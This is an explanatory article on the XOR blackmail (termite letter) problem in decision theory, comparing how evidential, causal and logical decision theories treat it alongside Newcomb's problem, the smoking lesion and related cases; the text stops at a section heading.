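# XOR blackmail and logical decision theory: which facts depend on a decision and which only correlate with it

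## The termite letter and the theories that disagree about it

XOR blackmail is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose under uncertainty. A homeowner receives a letter from someone who can predict her behavior. Its wording would make paying the sender $1,000 excellent evidence that the house has no termites, although paying has no effect on termites. Philosophers use the case to distinguish theories of rational choice that agree about most everyday decisions. Followers of evidential decision theory (EDT) pay. Followers of causal decision theory (CDT) and of the newer logical decision theories (LDT) refuse, but for different reasons.

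### The letter

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) pose this problem in *Functional Decision Theory*. An agent has heard a rumor that her house has a termite infestation, which would cost her $1,000,000 in damage, but she doesn't know whether it is true. A greedy predictor with a strong reputation for honesty finds out. The predictor, who can work out what the agent would do on receiving a particular letter, drafts one that asks for $1,000 and says it is sent if and only if exactly one of two things is true: the house is sound and the agent will pay, or the house has termites and the agent will refuse. The predictor predicts the agent's response and applies this rule, and the agent receives the letter. Should she pay?

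"XOR" is short for "exclusive or". In logic a plain "A or B" is true even when A and B are both true, while "A XOR B" is true only when exactly one of them is. Here A is "the house has termites" and B is "the agent would pay on receiving the letter", which gives four combinations:

| | Agent would pay | Agent would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| **Termites** | No letter | Letter |
| **No termites** | Letter | No letter |

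An agent who would pay gets the letter only when her house is free of termites, while one who would refuse gets it only when her house is infested, so the letter is always good news for the first and bad news for the second. Termites are equally common among both kinds of agent. Soares and Levinstein (2017) argue against paying in *Cheating Death in Damascus* on the grounds that people's willingness to pay such letters has no bearing on how often their houses have termites. Yudkowsky and Soares assume an infallible predictor only to keep the arithmetic short, and they regard substituting a fallible one as a trivial exercise.

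In Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, a draft from an online encyclopedia project, the sender attests that your building has termites XOR she predicted that you would send the money. With a perfect predictor, this is equivalent to the standard version. The difference is larger in the entry on LessWrong, the discussion site where much of this theory developed. There the sender never lies, but she does not commit to writing every time the statement would be true. She then has little to gain by writing to people who would refuse. She might still write to a few of them who do have termites, to build her credibility with the people who pay, and those few get a free warning. The "if and only if" in the standard version removes this discretion and is necessary for the table above.

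On the same LessWrong page Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote the 2017 paper, objects to the word "blackmail", since the case is not what people normally mean by it. A blackmailer threatens a harm that she can carry out or hold back. The sender of the termite letter did not bring the termites, and the LessWrong version has her say so. Nor does she threaten to bring any, and the payment buys no service from her. Arbital's name for the case, the Termites Dilemma, is the more accurate one, but "XOR blackmail" is what stuck in the journals. (Real threats are a different matter, because there the harm itself can depend on whether the victim would pay.)

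### Where the problem came from

The first version of the problem, which had no termites, appeared in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) under the name Evidential Blackmail. Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein wrote the paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on aligning advanced AI with human interests. MIRI announced it on December 16, 2014 (*New report*, 2014). A conference on artificial general intelligence accepted a shorter version for 2015, and later papers usually cite the problem under that date.

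Their agent is an AI system that has grown rich playing the stock market. It hears rumors about the chief executive of a company it has invested in. The system assigns a 0.4% chance to a scandal that would force the executive out, and expects to lose $150 million if that happens. An AI researcher known for her honesty has the system's source code and can predict its responses perfectly. She finds out whether there will be a scandal, then uses the same exclusive-or rule as the termite predictor to decide whether to demand $100 million.

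The researcher can predict the decision by reading or running the agent's source code, whereas the termite version simply stipulates that the predictor is good. The researcher also asks for two thirds of the damage, while the termite predictor asks for a thousandth. The higher price makes the case against paying easier to see, because an agent that pays hands over $100 million in a situation where a scandal was very unlikely before any message came.

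Philosophers already had a standard counterexample to EDT, the smoking lesion problem. In an imaginary world, smoking is harmless, but a lesion both gives people a taste for it and causes cancer. A follower of EDT gives up smoking because smoking would be bad news about the lesion, although quitting does nothing to prevent cancer. Soares and Levinstein chose the letter over this older case for two reasons. The smoking lesion works only if the smoker is unsure of her own desires, which is odd. The well-known "tickle defense" of EDT also uses self-knowledge to remove the correlation, and they hold that this defense fails against the letter. By 2017 Soares was telling the story with termites, both with Levinstein and with Yudkowsky. The story reached a leading philosophy journal when *The Journal of Philosophy* published *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020), a revised version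 of the workshop paper.

### Two ways of supposing that one acts

EDT, CDT and LDT share most of their machinery. All of them start from utility, a number for how much the agent wants an outcome; in these problems one dollar counts as one unit. The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability. A 0.4% chance of losing $150 million, for example, is an expected loss of $600,000. In symbols, for an act *a* and possible outcomes *o*:

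EU(*a*) = sum over all *o* of P(*o*, supposing *a*) × U(*o*)

The theories disagree about what "supposing" means. To evaluate an option, the agent constructs a hypothetical, a picture of how the world would look if she took that option, and she can construct it in more than one way.

Conditioning is the simplest. The conditional probability P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of *o* after the agent discards every possibility in which *a* is false and scales up the rest to add up to 1. Suppose it rains on 30 days out of 100, and a neighbor carries an umbrella on 27 of the wet days and 3 of the dry ones. Of the 30 days he carries it, 27 are wet, so seeing the umbrella raises the probability of rain from 30% to 90%.

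Intervening on a variable is different from observing it. Someone who pushes an umbrella into the neighbor's hand on a random morning learns nothing about the weather, and the probability of rain stays at 30%. The computer scientist Judea Pearl formalized this idea. His procedure is to draw a graph of what causes what, set one variable by hand, and recompute only the variables downstream of it. Setting X to x is written do(X = x). Arbital illustrates the contrast with a pair of sentences that philosophers have long used. "If Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, somebody else did" is true, since somebody shot him. "If Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, somebody else would have" is a much stranger claim, and accepting it requires something like believing in a second gunman.

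Under EDT, an agent chooses the act with the highest expected utility conditional on performing it. Once the homeowner has the letter, paying is correlated with a sound house and refusing with an infested one. She therefore appears to be choosing between losing $1,000 and losing $1,000,000, so she pays.

An agent following CDT chooses the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the act does not cause. Paying would cost her $1,000 and would not change the probability that termites are already in the walls, so she refuses.

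Under LDT, an agent chooses the best output of her decision function, counting everything that depends on that output. This function takes her beliefs, goals and observations and returns an act. Her brain computes it when she decides, and so would a copy of her or, in effect, a good enough model of her in a predictor's head. Whether the letter comes depends on the output, because the predictor works out what the function returns before deciding whether to send it. The homeowner again refuses to pay, since whether the house has termites doesn't depend on the output.

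### Newcomb's problem

LDT and CDT agree about the termite letter, but they disagree about Newcomb's problem, the most famous problem in decision theory. It is named after the physicist William Newcomb, and the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced it to the literature in 1969.

An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000. Box B is opaque and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only box B. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has already filled the boxes and left. The predictor put $1,000,000 in box B if and only if she predicted that the agent would take only box B.

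Under EDT the agent takes one box. Conditional on one-boxing, box B is full with probability 0.99, so her expected payoff is $990,000. Conditional on two-boxing, it is full with probability 0.01, and her expected payoff is $11,000. Under CDT she takes both boxes. Her act cannot change what is already in box B, so two-boxing pays exactly $1,000 more whatever the probability that it is full. Under LDT she takes one box, for roughly the reason she refused the letter's demand. The predictor's forecast depends on what her decision function returns, and the contents of box B depend on the forecast.

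| Theory | How the agent supposes an act | Newcomb's problem | Termite letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | Conditions on the act | One box | Pay |
| CDT | Intervenes on the act | Two boxes | Refuse |
| LDT | Supposes a different output of her decision function | One box | Refuse |

Opinion on Newcomb's problem has not settled in more than fifty years. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026), which seeks unambiguous definitions of EDT and CDT, treats the problem as far more controversial than the smoking lesion. This controversy limits the problem's use as evidence against EDT. The philosopher David Lewis complained in 1981 that EDT amounts to "an irrational policy of managing the news", with Newcomb's problem as his example. But Isaacs and Levinstein point out in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (2024) that other theories also favor one-boxing, for reasons unrelated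 to wanting good news. A better test would be a case where no other theory agrees with EDT. They count the termite letter as such a case, although they think an example of their own supports Lewis's charge more strongly.

### The family of logical decision theories

LDT is a family of theories, and according to Arbital's introduction, none is clearly ahead of the others in every respect. The oldest is timeless decision theory, which Yudkowsky developed and wrote up in 2010. Its slogan, as given in LessWrong's *Timeless decision theory*, is roughly that an agent should choose as though settling what the abstract computation inside her returns. The theory uses ordinary causal models with extra nodes that stand for logical facts. In his 2009 post *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the computer engineer Wei Dai remarked that Yudkowsky seemed unlikely to publish soon and proposed an alternative.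 In Dai's version, the agent is an algorithm that has its own source code, plus a string recording all its memories and sense data, and must pick an output string. This grew into updateless decision theory, in which the agent compares whole policies (rules saying which act to take on each possible observation) using the probabilities she held before observing anything. Functional decision theory (FDT) followed in 2017. Soares and Levinstein describe it as a generalization of Dai's theory and a successor to Yudkowsky's, and they acknowledge related ideas in earlier work by the philosophers Wolfgang Spohn, Christopher Meacham and David Gauthier. FDT has the fullest published treatment of the termite letter, so most of the detailed argument about the letter concerns FDT.

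### Which correlations count

The termite letter and Newcomb's problem look very similar. In both, a fact worth $1,000,000 is already fixed when the agent chooses, and her choice correlates with that fact without causing it. Giving up $1,000 would be good news about the fact. A follower of EDT gives up the money in both cases, and a follower of CDT keeps it in both. Only a follower of LDT chooses differently in the two cases, giving up the $1,000 in Newcomb's problem but keeping it when the letter arrives.

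Isaacs and Levinstein explain the split by dividing the state of the world into downstream factors, which the act influences, and upstream factors, which it does not. Under EDT, the agent weights each upstream factor by its probability conditional on her act, and under CDT, by its unconditional probability. FDT keeps the CDT equation and changes only which factors count as upstream. In Newcomb's problem, the money in box B is upstream of the physical act of taking the boxes but downstream of the decision function, while the termites in XOR blackmail are upstream of both the act and the decision function.

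The whole difference between LDT and its rivals depends on where one draws the boundary between facts that depend on a decision and facts that only correlate with it. Drawing it case by case to get the verdicts one already wanted would leave LDT with no content of its own. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) raises a version of this objection in defense of CDT. It compares four problems: a smoking lesion that affects desires, a smoking lesion that affects which decision rule a person uses, a Newcomb problem with the same prediction for every participant, and the standard Newcomb problem. Nearly everyone accepts CDT's verdict on the first, so anyone who rejects it on the last needs to explain where in the series they start to disagree. The paper also contends that in its own realistic version of Newcomb's problem, the old objection that followers of CDT end up poor would apply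 equally to FDT. If that is right, the presence of a predictor is not enough to determine whether a correlation counts as dependence. A defender of LDT needs a criterion that distinguishes the box from the termites by how each situation works, without considering the payoffs.

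## Why evidential decision theory pays

Under EDT, the homeowner treats her own act as a piece of news. She works out how things would probably stand if she learned that she had paid, does the same for refusing, and picks whichever would be the better thing to learn. Yudkowsky and Soares write the rule as choosing the act *a* that maximizes

E(V | OBS = *x*, ACT = *a*)

Here E(V) is the expected utility and *x* is everything she has observed, so she conditions on both the letter and the act.

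EDT also has attractions unrelated to XOR blackmail. A textbook chapter, *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, points out that conditional probability is much better understood than causation, which Bertrand Russell wanted to remove from the philosophical vocabulary. Also, if utility measures how desirable it would be for a proposition to be true, then on a standard account of utility, an act's expected utility under EDT is the desirability of performing it. Followers of CDT, by contrast, have to accept that a rational agent sometimes picks an act she finds less desirable than another available one.

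### A perfect predictor

The homeowner has observed the letter. Of the four combinations of termites and response, the sending rule leaves only two: she pays and the house is sound, or she refuses and it is infested. Therefore

P(termites | letter, pay) = 0

P(termites | letter, refuse) = 1

The expected utility of paying is −$1,000 and that of refusing is −$1,000,000, so she pays. Once she has the letter, these values don't depend on how seriously she took the rumor beforehand, even if she thought the chance of termites was one in a million. She would have paid any amount below $1,000,000.

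### A fallible predictor

Suppose that, before any letter is sent, 1% of payers and 1% of refusers have termites in their houses. Suppose too that the predictor is right 99% of the time about each group, and that its mistakes are unrelated to termites.

Among 10,000 homeowners who would refuse to pay, 100 have termites. The predictor correctly foresees refusal in 99 of those cases and sends the letter. She also sends it to 99 of the 9,900 homeowners without termites, because she wrongly expects them to pay. Half of the refusers who get a letter therefore have termites. Among 10,000 homeowners who would pay, she sends the letter to 1 of the 100 with termites and to 9,801 of the 9,900 without, so only about one recipient in 9,800 has termites.

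Bayes' rule gives the same result for any prior probability of termites *p* and any accuracy *r*:

P(termites | letter, refuse) = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*))

P(termites | letter, pay) = *p*(1 − *r*) / (*p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*r*)

With *p* = 0.01 and *r* = 0.99, the probability of termites given the letter is 0.5 if the agent refuses and about 0.0001 if it pays. The expected cost is $500,000 for refusing and about $1,102 for paying, so a follower of EDT still pays.

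She still pays when the predictor is much less accurate. Paying costs $1,000 and termites cost $1,000,000, so she pays whenever the gap between the two probabilities exceeds 0.001. At *r* = 0.5 the predictor is guessing, both probabilities equal *p*, and the gap is zero. Near *r* = 0.5, the gap is approximately 8*p*(1 − *p*)(*r* − 0.5). With a 1% prior, it reaches 0.001 at an accuracy of about 51.3%. With a 50% prior, it does so at 50.05%.

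### What the disposition costs

Paying looks like a bargain when you consider a single letter. You can see what it costs by averaging over everything that might have happened, as shown here for the original stock-trading version.

| | Agent disposed to pay | Agent disposed to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| **Scandal (0.4%)** | No message, loses $150 million | Message, loses $150 million |
| **No scandal (99.6%)** | Message, pays $100 million | No message, loses nothing |
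| **Average loss** | $100.2 million | $0.6 million |

Scandals cost both agents the same on average, so the difference between them comes entirely from the payments. As Soares and Fallenstein point out, a researcher who knows that an agent follows EDT can count on this income whenever there is no scandal. In the termite version with a 1% prior and a perfect predictor, the same disposition costs the agent only $990 on average, because the researcher demands much less.

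The large demand makes the original version more sensitive to the researcher's accuracy. If the researcher is right 99% of the time, an agent that refuses should think a scandal about 28% likely after getting the message. Its expected loss is then about $42.7 million, well below the $100 million demanded, so an EDT agent refuses. It pays $100 million only if the researcher's accuracy is above roughly 99.8%. A less accurate researcher would have to demand less. If the 99% accurate researcher demanded $40 million, she would collect from an EDT agent about 98.6% of the time.

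### Managing the news

Lewis (1988), in *Causal decision theory*, a reprint of his 1981 essay, argued that EDT gives the agent the wrong aim. In Newcomb problems, he wrote, a decision theory without causal notions leads people to seek "good news about matters which you have no control over". He also charged that EDT "commends the ostrich as rational". Lewis thought people should choose so as to bring about good outcomes, regardless of how pleasant the news from their choice would be.

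The letter illustrates the charge well. The homeowner pays $1,000 for good news about termites, but paying does nothing to protect her from them. Before any letter came, she would gladly have committed to refusing, and her defenders count this in her favor. Isaacs and Levinstein prefer their own Torture case as evidence for the charge, because the letter case needs an exotic predictor and its agent does not directly tamper with a signal to get better news.

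### The tickle defense and ratification

Defenders of EDT have long replied that people can notice their own motives, an argument the philosopher Ellery Eells developed in the early 1980s. Cases like the smoking lesion show how this reply works. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* gives a version with a gene in place of the lesion. A woman assigns a utility of 1 to smoking and −10 to cancer. She puts her chance of cancer at 80% if she smokes and 20% if she does not. Smoking then has an expected utility of −7 and abstaining −2, so under EDT she abstains.

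But the gene can make her smoke only by making her want to. If she notices the craving, the "tickle" that gives the defense its name, she already has evidence that she has the gene, and smoking adds no more. Her probability of cancer is then the same whether or not she smokes, so smoking comes out 1 unit ahead and she chooses it.

Nobody can count on a convenient craving, so Eells replaced it with something he thought a sophisticated agent always has, a full description T of her own beliefs and desires. Whatever lies behind both her act and the state of the world, he argued, can influence a rational agent's act only through those beliefs and desires. Once she knows T, her act A therefore has nothing more to tell her about the state S. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, writes this condition as

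P(S | A & T) = P(S | T)

When it holds, T "screens off" the state from the act, and the EDT calculation gives the same answer as the CDT one.

Richard Jeffrey, who gave EDT its canonical form, proposed a related test called ratification. The agent should choose the act that she expects will still look best once she has decided on it. Suppose that in Newcomb's problem she has decided to take one box. She is then confident that box B is full whatever she does next, and taking the other box as well would bring her another $1,000, so one-boxing fails the test. If she has decided to take both boxes, she expects box B to be empty and has no reason to change her mind. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that either test yields a version of EDT whose followers smoke and take both boxes. These agents usually leave Newcomb's problem with $1,000, so they miss out on the million that might attract someone to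 EDT.

Yudkowsky and Soares hold that neither device helps against the letter. The homeowner pays even if she knows herself perfectly, and even if she knows that she is going to pay. In the smoking case, the correlation runs through the smoker's desires, so knowing them removes it. But the homeowner's desires have no connection with termites until the predictor decides which letters to send, and a perfect predictor's sending rule correlates the act itself with termites. If T is any description of her mind that leaves both acts possible, P(termites | letter, pay, T) is still 0 and P(termites | letter, refuse, T) is still 1.

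Ratification also leads her to pay. Suppose she has settled on paying and considers backing out. If she backed out, the predictor would have foreseen it, and the letter would mean that her house has termites, so she sticks to paying. If she had settled on refusing, she would switch to paying for the same reason.

This argument works only if the predictor tracks the act. A predictor might instead read only the homeowner's settled intention, and err only when people slip at the last moment and do something else. A homeowner who knows her own intention then also knows what the predictor expected, and with the letter in her hand she can work out whether she has termites. Her act gives her no further evidence about the termites, so under EDT she keeps her $1,000. The claim that self-knowledge cannot help therefore holds for the infallible predictor that Yudkowsky and Soares stipulate, but for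 a fallible one it depends on where the errors come from. The 99% calculation assumed that the homeowner's act still carried information about the prediction after she had examined her motives.

### How far self-knowledge reaches

Eells and Jeffrey were rather vague about how an agent comes to know T. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, argues that she learns it by deliberating, and he starts from a difficulty that Brian Skyrms found. Skyrms modeled a follower of EDT who deliberates about Newcomb's problem by shifting her confidence toward whichever act currently has the higher expected utility. In his model, the correlation between her act and the money fades as she becomes sure what she will do. An agent who starts undecided leans toward one box, and the correlation weakens until the two acts have equal expected utility. She stops there, almost sure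 of one-boxing, and never reaches CDT's verdict.

In Huttegger's model, the correlation keeps fading for as long as the agent deliberates, even while the two acts are tied. This breaks the tie in favor of taking both boxes, and she ends up certain that she will. He limits this result to agents who act "with integrity", meaning that only their probabilities, their utilities and a decision rule they endorse determine what they do. If an agent thinks the predictor knows more than she does about how she decides, the correlation may never disappear for her.

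Lewis had already objected that a theory of choice should also guide people who are only partly rational and don't fully know their own motives. Huttegger replies that a fair comparison sets the best version of EDT against the best version of CDT, and that CDT also demands a lot of the people who follow it. This exchange matters little for the letter, because with a perfect predictor the gap between the two conditional probabilities stays at exactly 1 however long the homeowner deliberates, as long as she thinks both acts are possible.

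EDT can still disagree with CDT even where the correlation fades. Khan applies Huttegger's model to Death in Damascus, where Death has predicted which city a woman will be in tomorrow and will wait for her there. She can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Survival is worth 10 units, and fleeing subtracts 1. Each city looks worse to a follower of CDT as soon as she leans toward it, and under one refined version of the theory, she flees with probability 0.474.

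Khan shows that the result for a follower of EDT depends on the probability that Death is in Aleppo if she stays and the probability that he is there if she flees. Suppose these probabilities approach each other at equal speed as she deliberates. She becomes certain that she will stay if their sum starts above 0.9, and certain that she will flee if it starts below. When Death is equally reliable about both cities, the sum is 1, so she stays. She could arrive at 0.474 only if her deliberation followed one particular path.

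Isaacs and Levinstein describe a more direct limit. In some problems, such as their Torture case, the relevant evidence is the agent's actual choice, which no earlier feeling can screen off.

### A correlation the agent cannot imagine breaking

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a follower of EDT pays because of how she constructs hypotheticals. When she imagines an act, she keeps every correlation between that act and the world, whether or not it would still hold if she acted differently. Their example is an agent who can pick up either a $1 bill or a $100 bill. If she picked up the $1, she probably had a good reason, such as a stranger nearby who was buying $1 bills for $1,000. But if she had picked up the $1 *instead* of the $100, with everything else the same, she would have been $99 poorer. She needs the second hypothetical to choose between the bills, but conditioning on her act gives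 her the first.

This problem is worse when the agent is certain about what she will do. If she is sure that she will take the $1, she gives probability 0 to taking the $100. She cannot condition on an event of probability 0, so she leaves the $100 out of the comparison and takes the $1. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn noticed in 1977 that a follower of EDT will do anything at all if her beliefs about her own acts are extreme enough.

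The usual answer is that nobody should be so certain. A cosmic ray might strike her brain and make her take the $100 after all. Yudkowsky and Soares turn this answer into their Cosmic Ray problem, in which the agent again chooses between $1 and $100. With a tiny probability, a ray makes her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done, and if she learns this happened, she must pay $1,000 for a hospital check-up.

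Suppose she expects to take the $1. She would then take the $100 almost only if a ray had struck, so taking it is a sign of a $1,000 hospital bill and a net loss of $900. So she takes the $1. Her belief about herself turns out to be accurate, since people like her who take the $100 really do face the hospital bill.

Taking the $100 has the higher expected utility as long as the probability of a ray, given that she takes it, is below about 9.9%. That holds if she thinks she is more than about nine times as likely to take it of her own accord as because of a ray. EDT therefore leads her to make the worse choice only if she is already nearly certain that she will make it, but nothing in the EDT formula then corrects that expectation. An agent who faces the same bills, ray and hospital but starts out nearly certain that she will take the $100 takes it, and so confirms her belief too.

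Soares and Fallenstein had used a similar example to argue that adding uncertainty addresses the wrong problem. The uncertainty makes the conditional probabilities well defined, but they may still describe what could actually lead the agent to take the act, such as damage to its hardware. The agent needs to know what would happen if it took the act. Followers of CDT and FDT avoid this difficulty. If someone told them that they only ever took the $100 when a ray had struck, they would take it and prove the claim wrong.

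Whether the homeowner pays also depends on her beliefs about her own acts. If she gives paying any probability strictly between 0 and 1, she pays when she receives a perfect predictor's letter. If she is certain that she will pay, she cannot consider refusing, so she pays. She refuses only if she is already certain that she will refuse, because then she cannot consider paying. Yudkowsky and Soares, borrowing a criticism from the philosopher James Joyce, object that someone would first have to work out the right act by other means and then convince her that she was going to perform it. They argue that a theory that needs such help can hardly be the correct account of rational choice.

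CDT has a version of the problem too, since in Death in Damascus its followers' preferences reverse depending on what they expect themselves to do. Their preferences don't reverse with the termite letter, because paying is exactly $1,000 worse than not paying, whatever they expect to do.

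## What makes a dependency logical and not merely statistical

A follower of LDT needs a rule for distinguishing facts that depend on her decision from facts that only correlate with it. Yudkowsky and Soares propose asking of each fact whether it would be different if her decision function returned something different. If so, they say the fact subjunctively depends on the function's output.

A thought experiment from Yudkowsky's 2010 paper shows that followers of CDT already recognize a difference of this sort. A follower of CDT is offered two binding commitments. One makes her take only box B in Newcomb's problem and takes effect before the predictor makes a forecast. The other stops her from smoking in the smoking lesion problem and takes effect before any cancer spreads. She accepts the commitment to one-box, which is worth $979,000 to her if the predictor is 99% accurate. She rejects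 the commitment not to smoke because it would deprive her of a pleasure without improving her health.

### Calculators

Yudkowsky and Soares explain logical dependence with two pocket calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both computing 6288 + 1048. Their designs may differ, but if both work properly, both show 7336. Someone who reads one display knows what the other shows, although no signal passes between them. The behavior of both calculators subjunctively depends on the function they compute.

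Two calculators can give the same answer to the same problem without a common cause. Any two calculators on Earth share some history, but if aliens on the other side of the universe discovered arithmetic for themselves and built a calculator, it would still give the same answer as ours. Yudkowsky and Soares stay neutral about what sort of thing a function is, and say they speak of a logical object only to keep the exposition simple.

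Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. Suppose a scribe writes down whatever a calculator shows. What she writes depends causally on the display. It also depends subjunctively on the display, because she would have written a different number if the calculator had shown a different number.

Suppose that the Paris calculator is pink and that, by coincidence, a calculator in Tokyo is pink too. If the scribe had bought a green one, the Tokyo calculator would still be pink. The correlation is merely statistical, and would remain so even if it were stronger. Imagine a collector who keeps pairs of calculators only when their colors match. Within her collection, one calculator's color is perfect evidence about its partner's. But if she repaints one, its partner stays the same color, and the pair no longer belongs in the collection.

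Yudkowsky and Soares compare the act that a follower of CDT varies with a token, such as one printed letter "e", and the output that a follower of FDT varies with a type, such as the letter of the alphabet. (A function can return only one value on a given input, so the FDT agent is supposing something impossible, which raises problems of its own.)

### Twins and predictors

A distant fact can depend on a decision function because something else runs the same function. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent and her psychological twin, in separate rooms, must each cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000. If both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. A follower of CDT notes that defecting brings her an extra $1,000 whatever her twin does, so she defects. Her twin reasons the same way, and each leaves with $1,000.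 A follower of FDT treats her reasoning as taking place in both rooms and necessarily reaching the same result, so she cooperates.

Two agents who follow the same decision procedure can still act differently. Topper (2020) points out in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* that the procedure may tell them to flip a coin, in which case both decide to flip but may see different sides come up.

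A predictor doesn't have to run the agent's function. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, she might have a mental model of the agent, some notes on scratch paper or a computer simulation. She can often work out what the function returns by reasoning about it, just as a programmer can tell without running a program that it never prints a negative number. The sender of the termite letter might know that the homeowner follows LDT and work out from the theory that the homeowner will refuse to pay.

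Soares and Levinstein tie prediction more closely to copying. In the Death in Damascus problem, they picture Death running a copy or near copy of the agent's procedure as part of his own, and they say that good predictors in general use the same procedure as the agent or a similar one. Much then depends on what counts as similar, and they concede that FDT needs a full theory of this and that nobody has one.

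The order of events makes no difference. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026), which defends a modified FDT, describes a hypothetical predictor who makes a forecast before the agent chooses, runs an identical forecast afterwards, and then looks at the choice. The two forecasts must agree, and if the predictor is reliable they also match the choice. An agent who follows CDT still holds both forecasts fixed when she compares her options, even the later one, because her choice causes neither.

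### Imperfect links

Real predictors make mistakes, and so do calculators. A person who reads 7336 on one calculator can still be fairly sure what the other shows, even though she could be hallucinating or a cosmic ray could have struck the circuits. Yudkowsky and Soares say that errors weaken the link between act and prediction without eliminating it, because the two must match unless the predictor errs.

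Newcomb's problem shows how weak a logical dependency can be and still change which choice is better. Let *q* be the probability that the prediction follows the output of the agent's decision function; otherwise, the predictor's guess is unrelated to that output. Changing the output from two boxes to one raises the probability that box B is full by *q*. This adds *q* × $1,000,000 to the expected payoff but gives up $1,000, so one-boxing is better whenever *q* is above 0.001. If the unrelated guesses are coin flips, one-boxing is better whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

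However, a predictor can be very accurate even if *q* is low. In a town where 99% of people take one box, a predictor who always says "one box" is right about 99% of them, but *q* is 0 because her forecast would have been the same whatever any of them had decided.

An agent can also break the link deliberately. Soares and Levinstein discuss Arif Ahmed's variant of Death in Damascus. Death perfectly predicts the woman's choice of city, but for $1 she can buy a truly random coin. Death can foresee that she will buy it but not how it will land. If her life is worth $1,000 to her, buying the coin has an expected value of $499, whereas without it she is certain to die. She buys it under FDT but not under the versions of CDT that Soares and Levinstein consider. Under those versions she holds Death's location fixed, so at least one of the two cities always seems to be worth $500 or more to her,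 and she can go there without paying for the coin.

### The same numbers with and without a predictor

The smoking lesion problem shows that probabilities alone cannot settle whether a fact depends on a decision. Yudkowsky and Soares construct their version by changing the names in Newcomb's problem. In it, 99% of people with the lesion develop a fatal cancer, compared with 1% of people without it. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000.

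| Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion |
|---|---|
| Agent takes both boxes | Agent smokes |
| Agent is disposed to take both boxes | Agent has the lesion |
| Predictor expects both boxes | Agent gets cancer |
| Box B is empty | Agent dies |

Every probability carries over from Newcomb's problem to the smoking problem, so a follower of EDT can reuse her calculation, and she gives up smoking for the same reason that she took one box. A follower of CDT can reuse her causal graph, but a follower of FDT needs a new one. In Newcomb's problem, her graph has an arrow from the output of her decision function to the prediction, because the predictor built a model of her. In the smoking problem, there is no arrow from the output to the cancer, because the output doesn't affect how a tumor develops.

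To draw this graph, Yudkowsky and Soares have to specify how the lesion affects behavior. They suppose that the agent enjoys smoking if she has the lesion and mildly dislikes it if she does not. These two sets of preferences give two decision functions. The lesion determines which one her body runs but does not affect what either function returns. For the function she runs if she has the lesion, the chance of cancer is the same under both possible outputs. The expected value of smoking is therefore higher by *p* × $1,000, where *p* is the probability that she has the lesion.

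Two problems with identical probabilities can have different graphs, so the probabilities alone don't determine the graph. Yudkowsky and Soares take the graph as given, much as CDT takes a causal graph as given. They acknowledge that nobody has shown how to derive it from observation, which they think may be the largest open problem for FDT. A reader could therefore suspect that the person drawing the graph chooses the arrows that give the verdict she wants. For the lesion and the predictor, at least, we can check the arrows without considering payoffs. The predictor has a model of the agent, and we can ask what that model would output if the agent's function were different. The lesion includes no such model.

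Yudkowsky and Soares consider the smoking lesion a poor test case and recommend that philosophers abandon it. If everyone followed EDT, nobody would smoke, so smoking could not correlate with the lesion. The statistics must therefore come from people who decide in some other way, and the agent must be unaware of this.

### The two inputs of the termite letter

The sender of the letter uses the state of the house and a forecast of the homeowner's response. The forecast depends on the homeowner's decision function, but the state of the house does not, because nothing in the house computes her decision or responds to it. Soares and Levinstein conclude that the only thing paying changes is when the sender writes, which doesn't help the homeowner, and they call the correlation between paying and a sound house spurious.

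This correlation exists only among people who have received a letter. The sender writes only to homeowners who would pay and have no termites, or who would refuse and have termites, just as the collector keeps only matching calculators. The correlation is perfect within this group, but changing a homeowner's response would not change the condition of the house, or vice versa. Either change would only mean that the homeowner did not receive a letter.

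| Fact | Why it correlates with the act | Would it differ if the output differed? |
|---|---|---|
| Twin's choice | Twin runs the same function | Yes |
| Money in box B | Predictor models the function | Yes |
| Arrival of the letter | Sender models the function | Yes |
| Cancer in the smoking lesion | Lesion affects desires | No |
| Termites, among recipients | Sender selects who gets a letter | No |

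### Psychopath Button

Some facts are harder to classify. Soares and Levinstein consider a case by the philosopher Andy Egan in which a woman can press a button that kills all psychopaths. She would prefer a world without them, but she is quite confident that only a psychopath would press the button, and she would much rather live among psychopaths than die.

Under CDT, she treats being a psychopath as a fixed fact about herself. As she leans toward pressing, she becomes more confident that she is one, which makes pressing look worse. In the version of CDT that Soares and Levinstein examine, she ends up nearly sure that she won't press the button, though there may still be a small chance that she does.

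Under FDT, whether she should press depends on what psychopathy is. Soares and Levinstein favor defining it by how a person would act in various real and hypothetical circumstances. Her decision function determines how she would act. If it returned "press", she would be a psychopath and would die, so she does not press. The trait is itself a fact about what the function returns, so it depends on her decision without any twin or predictor.

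That seems right as far as it goes, but one output is a small part of a personality, and a single choice would not ordinarily make someone a psychopath. The story avoids this problem by assuming that only a psychopath would press. The verdict could also change if psychopathy were a brain condition that makes people more likely to press. Whether she had the condition would then not depend on her function's output, so she would have to use its prior probability. Soares and Levinstein mention this alternative in a footnote and say they in effect work it out in Murder Lesion.

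### Murder Lesion

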